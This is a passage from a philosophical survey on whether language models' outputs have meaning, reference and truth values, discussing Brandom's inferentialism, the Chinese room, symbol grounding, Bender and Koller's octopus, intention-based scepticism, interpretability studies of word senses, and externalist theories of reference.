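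This changes what it takes for a model's sentences to be true or false. If people can use a sentence to make a claim, they can also call it true or false, without any further link to the world. When a user says "What the chatbot wrote about Sydney is false", the user reads the output as an English sentence and undertakes a commitment incompatible with it. This requires the user, but not the chatbot, to take part in the practice of giving reasons. But if the chatbot itself writes "That is false", it rejects a claim only if it can undertake commitments, and otherwise it only produces the words.

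Brandom also holds that sentences have content because people use them to make claims and to give reasons for claims. On many other views, a model's words could have content, and even truth conditions, whether or not the model can assert anything. If Brandom is right, a model that can't undertake commitments may produce sentences that are true in English, but it doesn't mean anything by them. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* also shifts the focus from reference to commitment and accountability, for the simpler reason that a model could refer successfully and still state falsehoods.

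Brandom describes how people use "true", but this may not seem to explain why the Canberra sentence is true and the Sydney sentence is false. He can reply that the Canberra sentence is true because Canberra is the capital, which is a fact about Australian law. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the sentence is about Canberra. For human speakers, Brandom can support that assumption by appealing to the whole practice, in which people visit cities, read signs and correct one another, but a text-only model has only what people wrote down.

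### Norms and possible states

Hlobil and Brandom argue in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* that sentences people can give reasons for and against are connected to how things are, because the norms for making claims have the same structure as relations among possible states of the world. Horty calls the book a significant advance for Brandom's programme.

*Reasoning and Representing* (Brandom 2025) briefly sets out the result. One half of the result describes combinations of claims that a person can accept or reject. Some combinations are "out of bounds", meaning that nobody can be entitled to them. The other half comes from the philosopher Kit Fine's *truthmaker semantics*, which describes states, such as Canberra's being the capital. States can combine into larger states, some of which are impossible. Each sentence has *truthmakers*, the states that make it true, and *falsitymakers*,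 the states that make it false. A truthmaker and a falsitymaker of the same sentence always combine into an impossible state.

| Relation | Norms for claims | States of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Some premises imply A | Nobody can be entitled to accept all the premises and reject A | A state that makes all the premises true can't combine with one that makes A false |
| Some premises are incompatible with A | Nobody can be entitled to accept all the premises and accept A | A state that makes all the premises true can't combine with one that makes A true |

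Suppose a country can have only one capital. Then Sydney and Canberra can't both be Australia's capital, and nobody can be entitled to claim both that Sydney is the capital and that Canberra is. A person can still make both claims, although they shouldn't. Brandom uses the term *bimodal conceptual realism* for the view that the impossibility in the world and the norm for making claims have the same conceptual structure.

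This result presupposes truth conditions rather than producing them. The right-hand column starts by assigning truthmakers and falsitymakers to each sentence, which already specifies what would make the sentence true. We could instead try to build the states from the norms, by counting each combination of accepted and rejected claims as a "state" and calling it impossible if it is out of bounds. Accepting A would be the truthmaker of A, and rejecting A its falsitymaker. The two columns would then match perfectly, but only because the "states" are the combinations of claims relabeled, not states of Australia.

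The same limit applies to the book's definition of content. As Brandom (2025), in *Roles and Reasons*, explains, the definition starts with a set of sentences and a set I of good implications. Let ⟨Γ, Δ⟩ be an implication from premises Γ to conclusions Δ. Its *range of subjunctive robustness* contains the additions that would keep it good, or make it good if it isn't already:

RSR⟨Γ, Δ⟩ = {⟨X, Y⟩ : ⟨Γ ∪ X, Δ ∪ Y⟩ ∈ I}.

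For the inference from "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety flies", the range of premises that can be added without spoiling it includes "Tweety is small" but not "Tweety is a penguin". A sentence's content is then a pair of roles, its role as a premise and its role as a conclusion. This account defines inferential role exactly and handles inferences that extra information would spoil. But it takes the good implications as given and doesn't specify which possible state is actual.

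Hlobil and Brandom don't claim to derive truth conditions from norms. Rea Golan noted at the Zurich conference that they take no position on whether explanation should start with meaning or with use. Golan argued that starting with use is not enough, because norms for linguistic behaviour don't fully account for content. Treating denial as an act in its own right is relevant to Carnap's problem about "or" and "not", but solving that problem wouldn't explain what "Canberra is inland" is about.

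### Truth by agreement

Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's ideas to language models more directly. They reject truth-conditional semantics for models partly because it would imply that models generate language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that models' outputs are meaningless, so this argument won't persuade them. Arai and Tsugawa propose a *consensus theory of truth*, on which truth for a chatbot depends on its interaction with people.

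Arai and Tsugawa start from the fact that a text-only model is connected to the world only through people, who write its training text, rate its answers and talk to it. Suppose someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would probably come to believe that apples are rainbow-coloured. They conclude that nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. But a child who had never seen an apple could be misled in the same way, and we would say that the child had a false belief about apples. The example seems to show that a model can be wrong about apples, which is hard to explain if its words aren't about them.

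Arai and Tsugawa compare the feedback in fine-tuning to the sanctions that sustain a norm. People compare two answers to a prompt x, and a second model learns to give the preferred answer y_w a higher score r than the other answer y_l. Training makes this quantity small:

L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

E is an average over the comparisons, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scoring model gives "Canberra" two points more than "Sydney" and the rater prefers "Canberra", the loss is about 0.13. If the rater prefers "Sydney", the loss is about 2.13. Further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Arai and Tsugawa hold that this feedback establishes which sentences the model ought to produce, and that feedback from other AI systems can do the same.

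But a consensus can be wrong. If every rater thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney", but the capital will still be Canberra. If the raters looked it up, they would say they had been wrong all along. Arai and Tsugawa could appeal to the agreement of a larger community, but that can be mistaken too. They also describe some model errors as departures from actual facts, and it is hard to see what those facts are if truth is only agreement. People also prefer answers for being polite or well organised, so a preferred answer isn't necessarily one the rater would accept as true.

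Arai and Tsugawa class Brandom's view as a consensus theory, but Brandom argues that a community's verdict does not decide what is correct. In his account, Ben can take everyone else to be wrong about the capital, they can take him to be wrong, and no one's score is final. Brandom distinguishes what people *take* someone to be committed to from what that person *is* committed to, and he uses this distinction to answer critics who say his theory loses contact with the world. In later work he adds that the world itself has a conceptual structure. Arai and Tsugawa doubt that this claim fits language models, which they think are best understood as not describing how the world is structured. They therefore lack much of what Brandom could use to explain how a consensus goes wrong.

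### In the game without playing it

A model might depend on a community's practice without being a member of that community. The independent philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes this view in a reply to Bender and other critics of language models. The blog post *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* quotes and summarises his reply. Wolfendale agrees that current systems have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world, but doesn't think this makes their outputs meaningless.

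Wolfendale notes that people talk meaningfully about black holes, stock markets and bowel cancer without first-hand experience by relying on experts. He thinks models may pick up some socially grounded content in the same way, from the human language they compress. He compares a model's outputs to rumours to explain how words could have content without a speaker's intention behind them. A rumour comes from a diffuse social process, and perhaps nobody can say what the original speaker meant, but people can still understand it, question it and try to trace it to its source.

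Rumours can be false, so the comparison with them shows how a sentence could have a truth value without one identifiable person being answerable for it. This fits Brandom's account of "true", since anyone who hears a rumour can accept or reject it. But the people who pass on a rumour speak the language and could, if asked, say whether they believe it. A model can produce a sentence that nobody has said before, which may not be traceable to any speaker. Its content would then have to come from how people use the individual words.

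Wolfendale also warns against treating meaning as all or nothing. People gossip, speak carelessly and say things they later revise. He thinks they differ from models because we can ask people for their reasons and change their views. Some critics think this difference excludes models from the practice of giving reasons altogether.

### Whether a model can hold a commitment

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, a 2026 paper, argues that language models conform to patterns of inference but do not follow rules. Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends this argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. When adults correct a child, they treat the child as having made a claim and as answerable for it. Training a model, even with human feedback, only adjusts the probabilities of its outputs. The paper concludes that chatbots simulate assertion, offering reasons and retracting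 statements when challenged without undertaking any commitments. Sambrotta suggests calling their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but for which no one takes responsibility.

The distinction between following a rule and conforming to one is important, but a description of a model's training doesn't show which the model does. That description doesn't mention commitments, but neither would a full description of a child's brain. Brandom thinks people have commitments because participants in a practice treat one another as having them, so the critics need to explain why we couldn't treat models the same way.

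One explanation, from Sambrotta's earlier paper, is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can sanction them, and machines can't experience anything as a punishment or a reward. But Brandom allows for sanctions that consist only of a change in what someone is entitled to do. If Ann keeps getting capitals wrong, Ben can stop accepting her word about geography, whether or not she minds. People can also stop relying on a chatbot's answers. The harder question is whether the chatbot can recognise that it has lost their trust and has something to put right.

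Several speakers at the Zurich conference argued that models can't take part in the practice of giving reasons. Bahareh Izadi held that a participant must recognise others' authority to hold it to account, undertake commitments and have a standing in the linguistic community, and that models meet none of these conditions. Hlobil argued that AI systems can't genuinely follow norms unless their nature sets a standard of well-being for them. Reto Gubelmann thought that following norms might require the ability to set one's own goals and sometimes violate them. By contrast, Marchettoni (2025) holds in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that an AI system belongs in that space if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. Hlobil's condition would exclude even a system that played the game perfectly, so better performance can't settle this part of the dispute.

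Izadi's conditions are closer to being testable. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and treated its answer as a set of commitments. Muhammad then introduced more morally loaded terms and an imagined research finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing what it had said. A single answer from one model is weak evidence, but the test is the right kind, because a participant whose claim fails has to give up whatever depended on it, not just be willing to talk about revision.

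Allen's Elenchus system shows that a language model can be useful in the practice of giving reasons without holding any commitments in it. A human expert states what they accept and reject about a topic, and the model points out combinations it judges incoherent. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it or dispute the incoherence, and the system records an implication only if the expert accepts the model's objection. The model contributes knowledge of which claims conflict, but the expert remains answerable for every claim. In a test on a standard for describing where data comes from, one session brought up tensions that matched documented decisions by the standard's designers.

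## The case that text alone gives no meaning

Conceptual role theorists and inferentialists disagree about what meaning requires, but both start from relations among sentences. Some sceptics reject that starting point because they think a system's words mean nothing, however many of these relations it learns, unless something outside the text connects the words with things or with a speaker's purposes.

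### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the instructions to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that he is giving answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since he does everything a computer would do and still understands no Chinese.

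Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger. The program used stored relations between concepts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* links to conceptual role semantics. Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man in the room doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about hamburgers. But a sentence can be false even if its producer doesn't understand it. If Searle gives a wrong answer about the hamburger, a Chinese reader will call it false, and the reader isn't obviously mistaken just because Searle doesn't understand the answer.

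In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as the decipherers of ancient scripts did, because they know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, instead of meaning that is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

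Harnad proposed that a system learn to pick out some categories, such as horses, from sensory input, and then define other words in terms of those, so that not every word needs its own connection with the world. He suggested neural networks for learning the sensory categories. A text-only language model is a neural network, but it receives only symbols, so it is in the position of the first-language learner.

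In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this kind of argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs each expression in E with the communicative intents in I that people can use it to evoke, and understanding as working out the intent behind an expression. These intents are about something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. They argue that a model trained only on expressions has no way to learn the intents paired with them.

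In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It gets through small talk easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A is satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into it. When a bear chases A and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

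Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a chatbot's training text contains a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and nobody could memorise a response to each. But a model that generalises doesn't need to memorise responses. The argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of what models would be able to do.

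Without the prediction, the argument assumes that expressions carry too little information about what they are paired with. Bender and Koller make two large concessions here. They argue that a model trained on Java code alone couldn't learn to run programs, but accept that real collections of code include tests that state what a program should output. They count these tests as partial grounding if the developers equip the model to recognise them. They also accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from datasets that label one sentence as following from another. Ordinary text is full of "so", "therefore" and "that can't be right", which give much the same information as those labels. It is hard to see why a model could learn something about meaning from the labels but nothing from these words. The octopus example is therefore a better argument against learning reference from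 text than against learning inferential role.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is that a speaker's intention determines which proposition she expresses. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she could be talking about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and the sentence might be true on one reading and false on the other. On their view, which of the two she has said depends on which she intended.

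They support it with a case in which Sita thinks she sees the animal, but the thing in the window is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat, which would make what she said true. Yet most of us would judge that she has said something false, because she meant the animal. The truth of other sentences also seems to depend on what the speaker has in mind. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she is comparing him with people in general.

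Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument for sentences that aren't obviously ambiguous, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The same string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. To use a sentence with its meaning in a particular language, they argue, a speaker needs beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. For example, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought involving her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

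The second premise is that language models have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that tokens are frequent strings of characters, not units of meaning, and that a model represents "bat" with the same vector, or list of numbers, in both of its senses. The same kind of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, so they see no sign in its vectors that the vectors stand for words. They also appeal to the training objective, but as Piantadosi and Hill pointed out, we can't infer from the objective what a model has developed inside.

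If both premises are right, a model's outputs express no propositions. But the first premise is stronger than Sita's case supports. Her intention selects one of two meanings that "bat" already has in English, which doesn't show that a sentence produced without an intention has no meaning. At a railway station, software might assemble the announcement "The 9.15 is running ten minutes late" from recorded words and a signal from the track. Nobody intended to say that the train was late, yet passengers will call the announcement false if the train is on time. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the engineers intended such announcements in advance. But a chatbot's developers also intend people to read its outputs as English. That would settle which language the outputs are in, though not which kind of bat they are about.

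Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. They compare the outputs to the ant's trail, which in their version reads "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita would automatically read the trail as a sentence, but if pressed she would agree that it had no meaning. They call what she reads into it *ersatz meaning*, which comes from pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. The pretence is often useful. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot's answer mentions bats, the user will take "bats" to mean the animals, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. In this way, the user learns something true.

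This explains how readers get beliefs from a chatbot, but not why so many of those beliefs are true. An ant's trail doesn't reliably indicate what is stuck in a window, whereas a chatbot's answers about bats are usually right, and any explanation of that has to include the people who knew about bats and wrote about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how we gain knowledge from outputs that nobody has asserted.

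### Two senses of "bat" inside a model

The claim that "bat" always gets the same vector is true only of the first step. A model looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its *input embedding*, and then revises it over many layers using the surrounding text. As *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains, "bank" has the same input embedding in "central bank" and "river bank" but can have different vectors in later layers.

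Even input embeddings contain information about meaning. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 embeddings of an older model, RoBERTa, into 200 clusters. They list 67 clusters whose members seem to be related in meaning, such as body parts, clothing and family relations. Another cluster contains endings of place names, including "ville" and "ford". Training can therefore recover some of the information that tokens leave out.

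*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the vectors that three models gave a word in two contexts, such as "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear". In the largest model, the typical distance between the two vectors rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, where 0 means they point in the same direction. It then fell to 0.42 in the late layers, even as the model's predictions for the two contexts became more different.

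Scott and colleagues also moved vectors from one context to the other. When they did this in the early layers of the largest model, about a quarter of its ten most likely next tokens matched those for the vector's original context. This rose to about two thirds in the middle layers and 95 per cent in the late ones. This looks rather like an implicit intention as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, since an internal state that varies with the word's sense helps to explain the output.

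The late-layer result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model computes its predictions from those vectors. One example pair, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is also puzzling. The sentences are identical up to "bank", and these models use only the text so far, so their vectors for "bank" must be identical too. A word's vector can also change with its context even if its sense doesn't. Scott and colleagues checked for this with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller differences, but those contexts are unusually alike.

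Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used a better comparison. Half of their 1,112 sentence pairs use a word in the same sense, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. The other half use it in different senses, as when one "space" is where astronauts walk. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, and checked whether the strongest feature changed when the sense did. In GPT-2 small, deeper layers were better at separating different senses, and so was attention, the part of the network that brings in information from other words.

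Models separate some word senses better than others. In *Is It JUST Semantics?*, Sheffield, Misra and colleagues (2025) asked models with up to 70 billion parameters whether two sentences used a word in the same way. The models clearly distinguished the different senses of "bat" and of "bank", but did much worse with "just". In "Betsy just eats chicken nuggets", the word excludes other foods. When someone in a haunted house says, "The lights in this place just turn on and off", it suggests a lack of explanation.

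An image generator gives some idea of how a system can lack a settled sense of a word. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that the prompt "a bat" activated features for both the animal and baseball, although the system drew a flying bat all five times. Strengthening the baseball features made a baseball bat appear next to the animal, and strengthening them further usually replaced the animal with a baseball player. The system isn't a chatbot, but its pictures clearly show that internal states can determine which sense of a word is expressed.

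So the argument that models can't distinguish the two senses of "bat" fails. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say, correctly, that sorting uses of "bat" into two groups doesn't make a model's vectors about mammals or sports equipment. But Sita's concept of the animal is presumably a pattern in her brain, which we could also interpret in many ways, and they take it for granted that her concept is about bats. If it is about bats because she has had contact with bats, their argument depends on the same point as Bender and Koller's, which they wanted to avoid. If it is about bats because of its role in her reasoning or the history of the word, a model's vectors might have some of the same content.

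### English with other meanings

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give an argument that doesn't depend on how vectors work. It responds to Lederman and Mahowald, who compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopied book is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote a model's training text spoke *English\**, a language with the syntax of English but completely different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility in the language of the training text, not to intelligibility itself.

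Text in English\* couldn't have the same statistics as text in English if only a few words differed in meaning. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" swapped meanings, well-informed people would write that Sydney is the capital and that Canberra has the famous harbour bridge, and a model would learn different probabilities. For the text to stay the same, changes elsewhere in the language would have to compensate.

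Such a language is easy to define if, like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, we treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Let π be a one-to-one rearrangement of the worlds. If a sentence expresses the set S in English, let it express π(S) in English\*. Then

S ⊆ T if and only if π(S) ⊆ π(T),

so one sentence follows from another in English\* exactly when it does in English. Incompatible sentences also stay incompatible. If π leaves the actual world in place, every sentence keeps its truth value as well. People who knew everything and wrote only truths could therefore produce the same text in either language.

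Real people don't know everything, and they write "It's raining" because they have looked outside. In English\*, the sentence would express a contorted condition that happens to match the rain in the actual world but not in others. It would be only a coincidence that looking outside told people whether that condition held, and it is hard to see why we should say that they were speaking English\* rather than English. We could instead imagine a different world, in which something else follows the same pattern as rain here. The text might then be the same, but the world would be different as well as the language.

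What people write depends on what their words mean, so a change in meaning would normally change the statistics and therefore the model. Holding the mercury in a thermometer at the same level while changing the temperature wouldn't show that thermometers are insensitive to temperature. The thought experiment does support the weaker conclusion that something besides the statistics must help make a model's words English, since the statistics alone don't rule out English\*.

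### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that patterns in text reflect the structure of the world, because people use language to describe a world they share. But they argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People connected the word "Paris" with the city by perceiving and acting in the world and by answering for what they said, while models recombine the text that resulted.

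Floridi and colleagues compare two ways in which someone in a situation h might arrive at claims about the world. The person could consult reliable texts and interpret them, which gives a set of propositions P_human(h). Or the person could ask a model and interpret its output, which gives P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and otherwise it contains a hallucination, as when Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that the airline didn't have. The standard is what the texts support, so an answer can be false without being a hallucination if the texts are wrong. In both cases, a person turns the words into propositions. The model supplies only a string.

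They argue that models have no grounding of their own because models have no experience of the world. They say the same of systems that process photographs or a robot's sensor readings, since they regard these inputs as further representations. If they are right, adding pictures to a model's training wouldn't ground it. But they accept that a person can become connected with Paris by reading what others have written about it, so they need to explain why the same text doesn't connect a model with Paris. Perhaps the difference is that a human reader already has other grounded words, as Harnad's second-language learner does.

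### What a sceptic can say about a false output

If a chatbot outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a sceptic of this kind can say only that the sentence is false as the reader interprets it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation".

However, the reader can't be free to choose any interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend the one expected to benefit the reader most, which works well for "bat". But it could hide the mistake in the Sydney sentence, because a generous reader could take "capital" to mean "largest city" and learn something true. To count the sentence as an error, we have to give "capital" its ordinary English meaning, and any competent reader who knows the facts will then call the sentence false. The sceptic has to say that these readers agree about an English sentence, but not about anything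 the chatbot's output means.

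## The case that words inherit reference from the training text

*Externalists* about reference think a chatbot's sentence about Sydney can be false in its own right. On their view, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the history of the word's use, and a model's words have much the same history as ours. But externalism doesn't support the claim that inferential role is enough for reference, because the main arguments for externalism are cases in which two words have the same inferential role but refer to different things.

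### Same role, different reference

On Putnam's (1975) Twin Earth, "water" refers to XYZ, not H₂O. Putnam set the case before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, so a woman on Earth and her double had no beliefs that could tell the two liquids apart. Their words still differed in reference because their communities had used them around different liquids. If both pointed at the same bottle of H₂O and said "That is water", the woman from Earth would be right and her double would be wrong.

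Saul Kripke argued for a similar view of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Someone first attaches a name to a person or thing, by pointing at it or describing it, and other people pick up the name from those who already use it. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to whatever was first given the name, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. Many people know only that Feynman was a famous physicist and that Gell-Mann was another. The two names have nearly the same role in these people's thinking, but they refer to different men.

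Harman's long-armed roles would differ in these cases because they include the liquids and the physicists themselves. The patterns of inference a model could learn from text don't include either.

### Peano and arithmetic

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen used these ideas to defend language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They imagine that a friend, Luke, sends you the message "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke had never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read an article that contained only that sentence. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only belief about Peano is wrong. But Luke still seems to have said something false about Peano, rather than something true about Gödel.

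A text-only model is in Luke's position with every name in its training data. Bender and Koller had argued that the form of a word can't determine what it is about. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this because they think models receive more than form. The training text contains the name "Peano" because people used it to talk about Peano, and that history may be enough to connect the model's use of the name with him. Mandelkern and Linzen think the main question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name, and they cautiously answer that it does.

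Externalists can also reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from English\*. They can agree that training on English\* and training on English would produce identical models, but argue that the models' words would still differ in reference, as "water" does on the two planets, because different communities wrote the text.

### How reference could survive training

Training turns text into billions of numbers, so externalists have to explain why the connection with Peano survives training. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the training text. His claim is about what the words refer to, not what a model intends to refer to, and he assumes that models have no mental states. He extends the argument to words for natural and social kinds, which would presumably include "capital".

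Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), explain how new sentences could inherit meaning. They explore what they call *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are a cultural technology like libraries and printing presses, with no beliefs or intentions. If so, any meaning in a model's output must be *derivative*, like the meaning of a photocopied book.

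Copying words isn't enough to make a meaningful sentence, however. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that outputs words drawn at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to the poet, but if it produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be a meaningless accident. Another program replaces the names in existing sentences. It might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

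A grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, so Lederman and Mahowald also require a language model to be sensitive to whether its training text is *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models seem to meet this condition, since they mostly produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy is meaningful only because it preserves what the author wrote. Someone who copied a book by hand carelessly enough would lose the author's meaning. This is true, but a careless copyist loses the meaning by garbling the sentences. "Plato was born in 1564" isn't garbled, and neither are most of the new sentences models write.

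In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a different account, designed for AI systems rather than people. They compare what a system has learned about a name to a file of information. They hold that the name refers to the *dominant causal source* of that information, whether or not it is true. Most of the information about Peano in a model's training text comes from his life and work, so on this account the model's "Peano" refers to him.

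This account may give a different result for Luke. His file contains only one piece of information, and if the article's writer confused the two men, that information came from Gödel's work. Luke's "Peano" would then arguably refer to Gödel, making Luke's message true. The same problem could arise for a model if its training text mentions an obscure person only once and gets the facts wrong.

Jessica Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes two ways for words to get meaning. On a *subjectivist* view, they get it from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. On a *consumerist* view, they get it from the language, whatever its users believe or intend. Pepp thinks that human words have meaning in both ways and a model's words only in the second. Her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's objections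 to the theory that descriptions determine what a name refers to. The consumerist view is easiest to accept for a word like "Canberra". It is harder to accept for "bat", which has two meanings in English, so something other than the language has to select one.

### The intention to keep the reference

Kripke thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If he named his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he wouldn't be using the name to refer to the emperor. The pet's name would still trace back causally to the emperor, so a causal link isn't enough to preserve reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this point against Mandelkern and Linzen, as does Ostertag (2025) in *Language Models and Externalism*.

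Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it. It may be little more than an intention to belong to a language community. They see no clear argument either way about whether models can have this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. In their version of the Peano case, the speaker defers to the article because she acquired a concept of Peano from it, and this concept explains why she uses the name. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept to explain her new use. They argue that models have no such concepts.

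Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, argues that models don't need to intend to keep a word's existing reference. Human speakers need this intention because they are free to take a name and use it for something else, such as a pet aardvark. It matters mainly when they first learn the name, and after that they only need to have no conflicting intention. But developers build models to keep using words as the training text does, so a model's design preserves the reference.

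Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models don't learn words the way people do, and that a model without perception can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red. Koch answers that the model only has to continue the same practice, by whatever mechanism, and that Kripke never required speakers to be able to recognise what they refer to.

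Green proposes instead that a system uses real words, with their usual meanings, if it produces them in a way that is sensitive to grammar. He notes that he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Koch replies that this too requires an intention to produce a sentence of Swahili. A competent English speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't used the word.

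A harder problem for Koch is that chatbots can change how they use a name. If a user writes "My aardvark's name is Napoleon. What should I feed Napoleon?", a chatbot will probably suggest insects. Its design therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep using "Napoleon" to refer to the emperor.

But this is an even bigger problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Something inside the model must differ between a conversation about the emperor and one about the pet, or its answers wouldn't differ in the right way. This is close to what they require of a person who uses "Peano" for both a mathematician and an aardvark. If they reply that the model's internal states aren't concepts because they have no content, they need to explain why a model can't get a concept from text when the person in their example got her concept of Peano from a web page.

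### What the history of a word leaves open

Ostertag also argues that a word's history can't fully explain its reference. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, which was never here, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which has been present wherever people have used the word for H₂O. The first use doesn't explain this either, since anyone who points at water also points at oxygen. Appealing to our deference to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", may not help. Chemists use the word differently in different experiments, and Ostertag doubts that an externalist can explain which uses we defer to without mentioning anyone's beliefs.

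He is right that history alone is not enough, but what it fails to explain fully is how people gave the word its reference. Koch needs only the claim that models inherit that reference. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

Inferential role may help to determine what a word refers to where history alone does not. People infer "you can drink it" from "it's water" but not from "it's oxygen", which could be part of why "water" refers to the compound. Role and history would then both contribute to reference, as in Block's two-factor theory.

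Names that many people share raise a similar problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that "Muhammad" may have no dominant causal source in a model's training text, or the source may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This would follow if a model had only one file for each name, but its internal states vary with context, and it got this customer's name from the conversation. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference but argues that a causal chain doesn't explain how a model selects the right information for a name in context. A model can distinguish Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, and to explain that we have to look at how it organises what it has learned.

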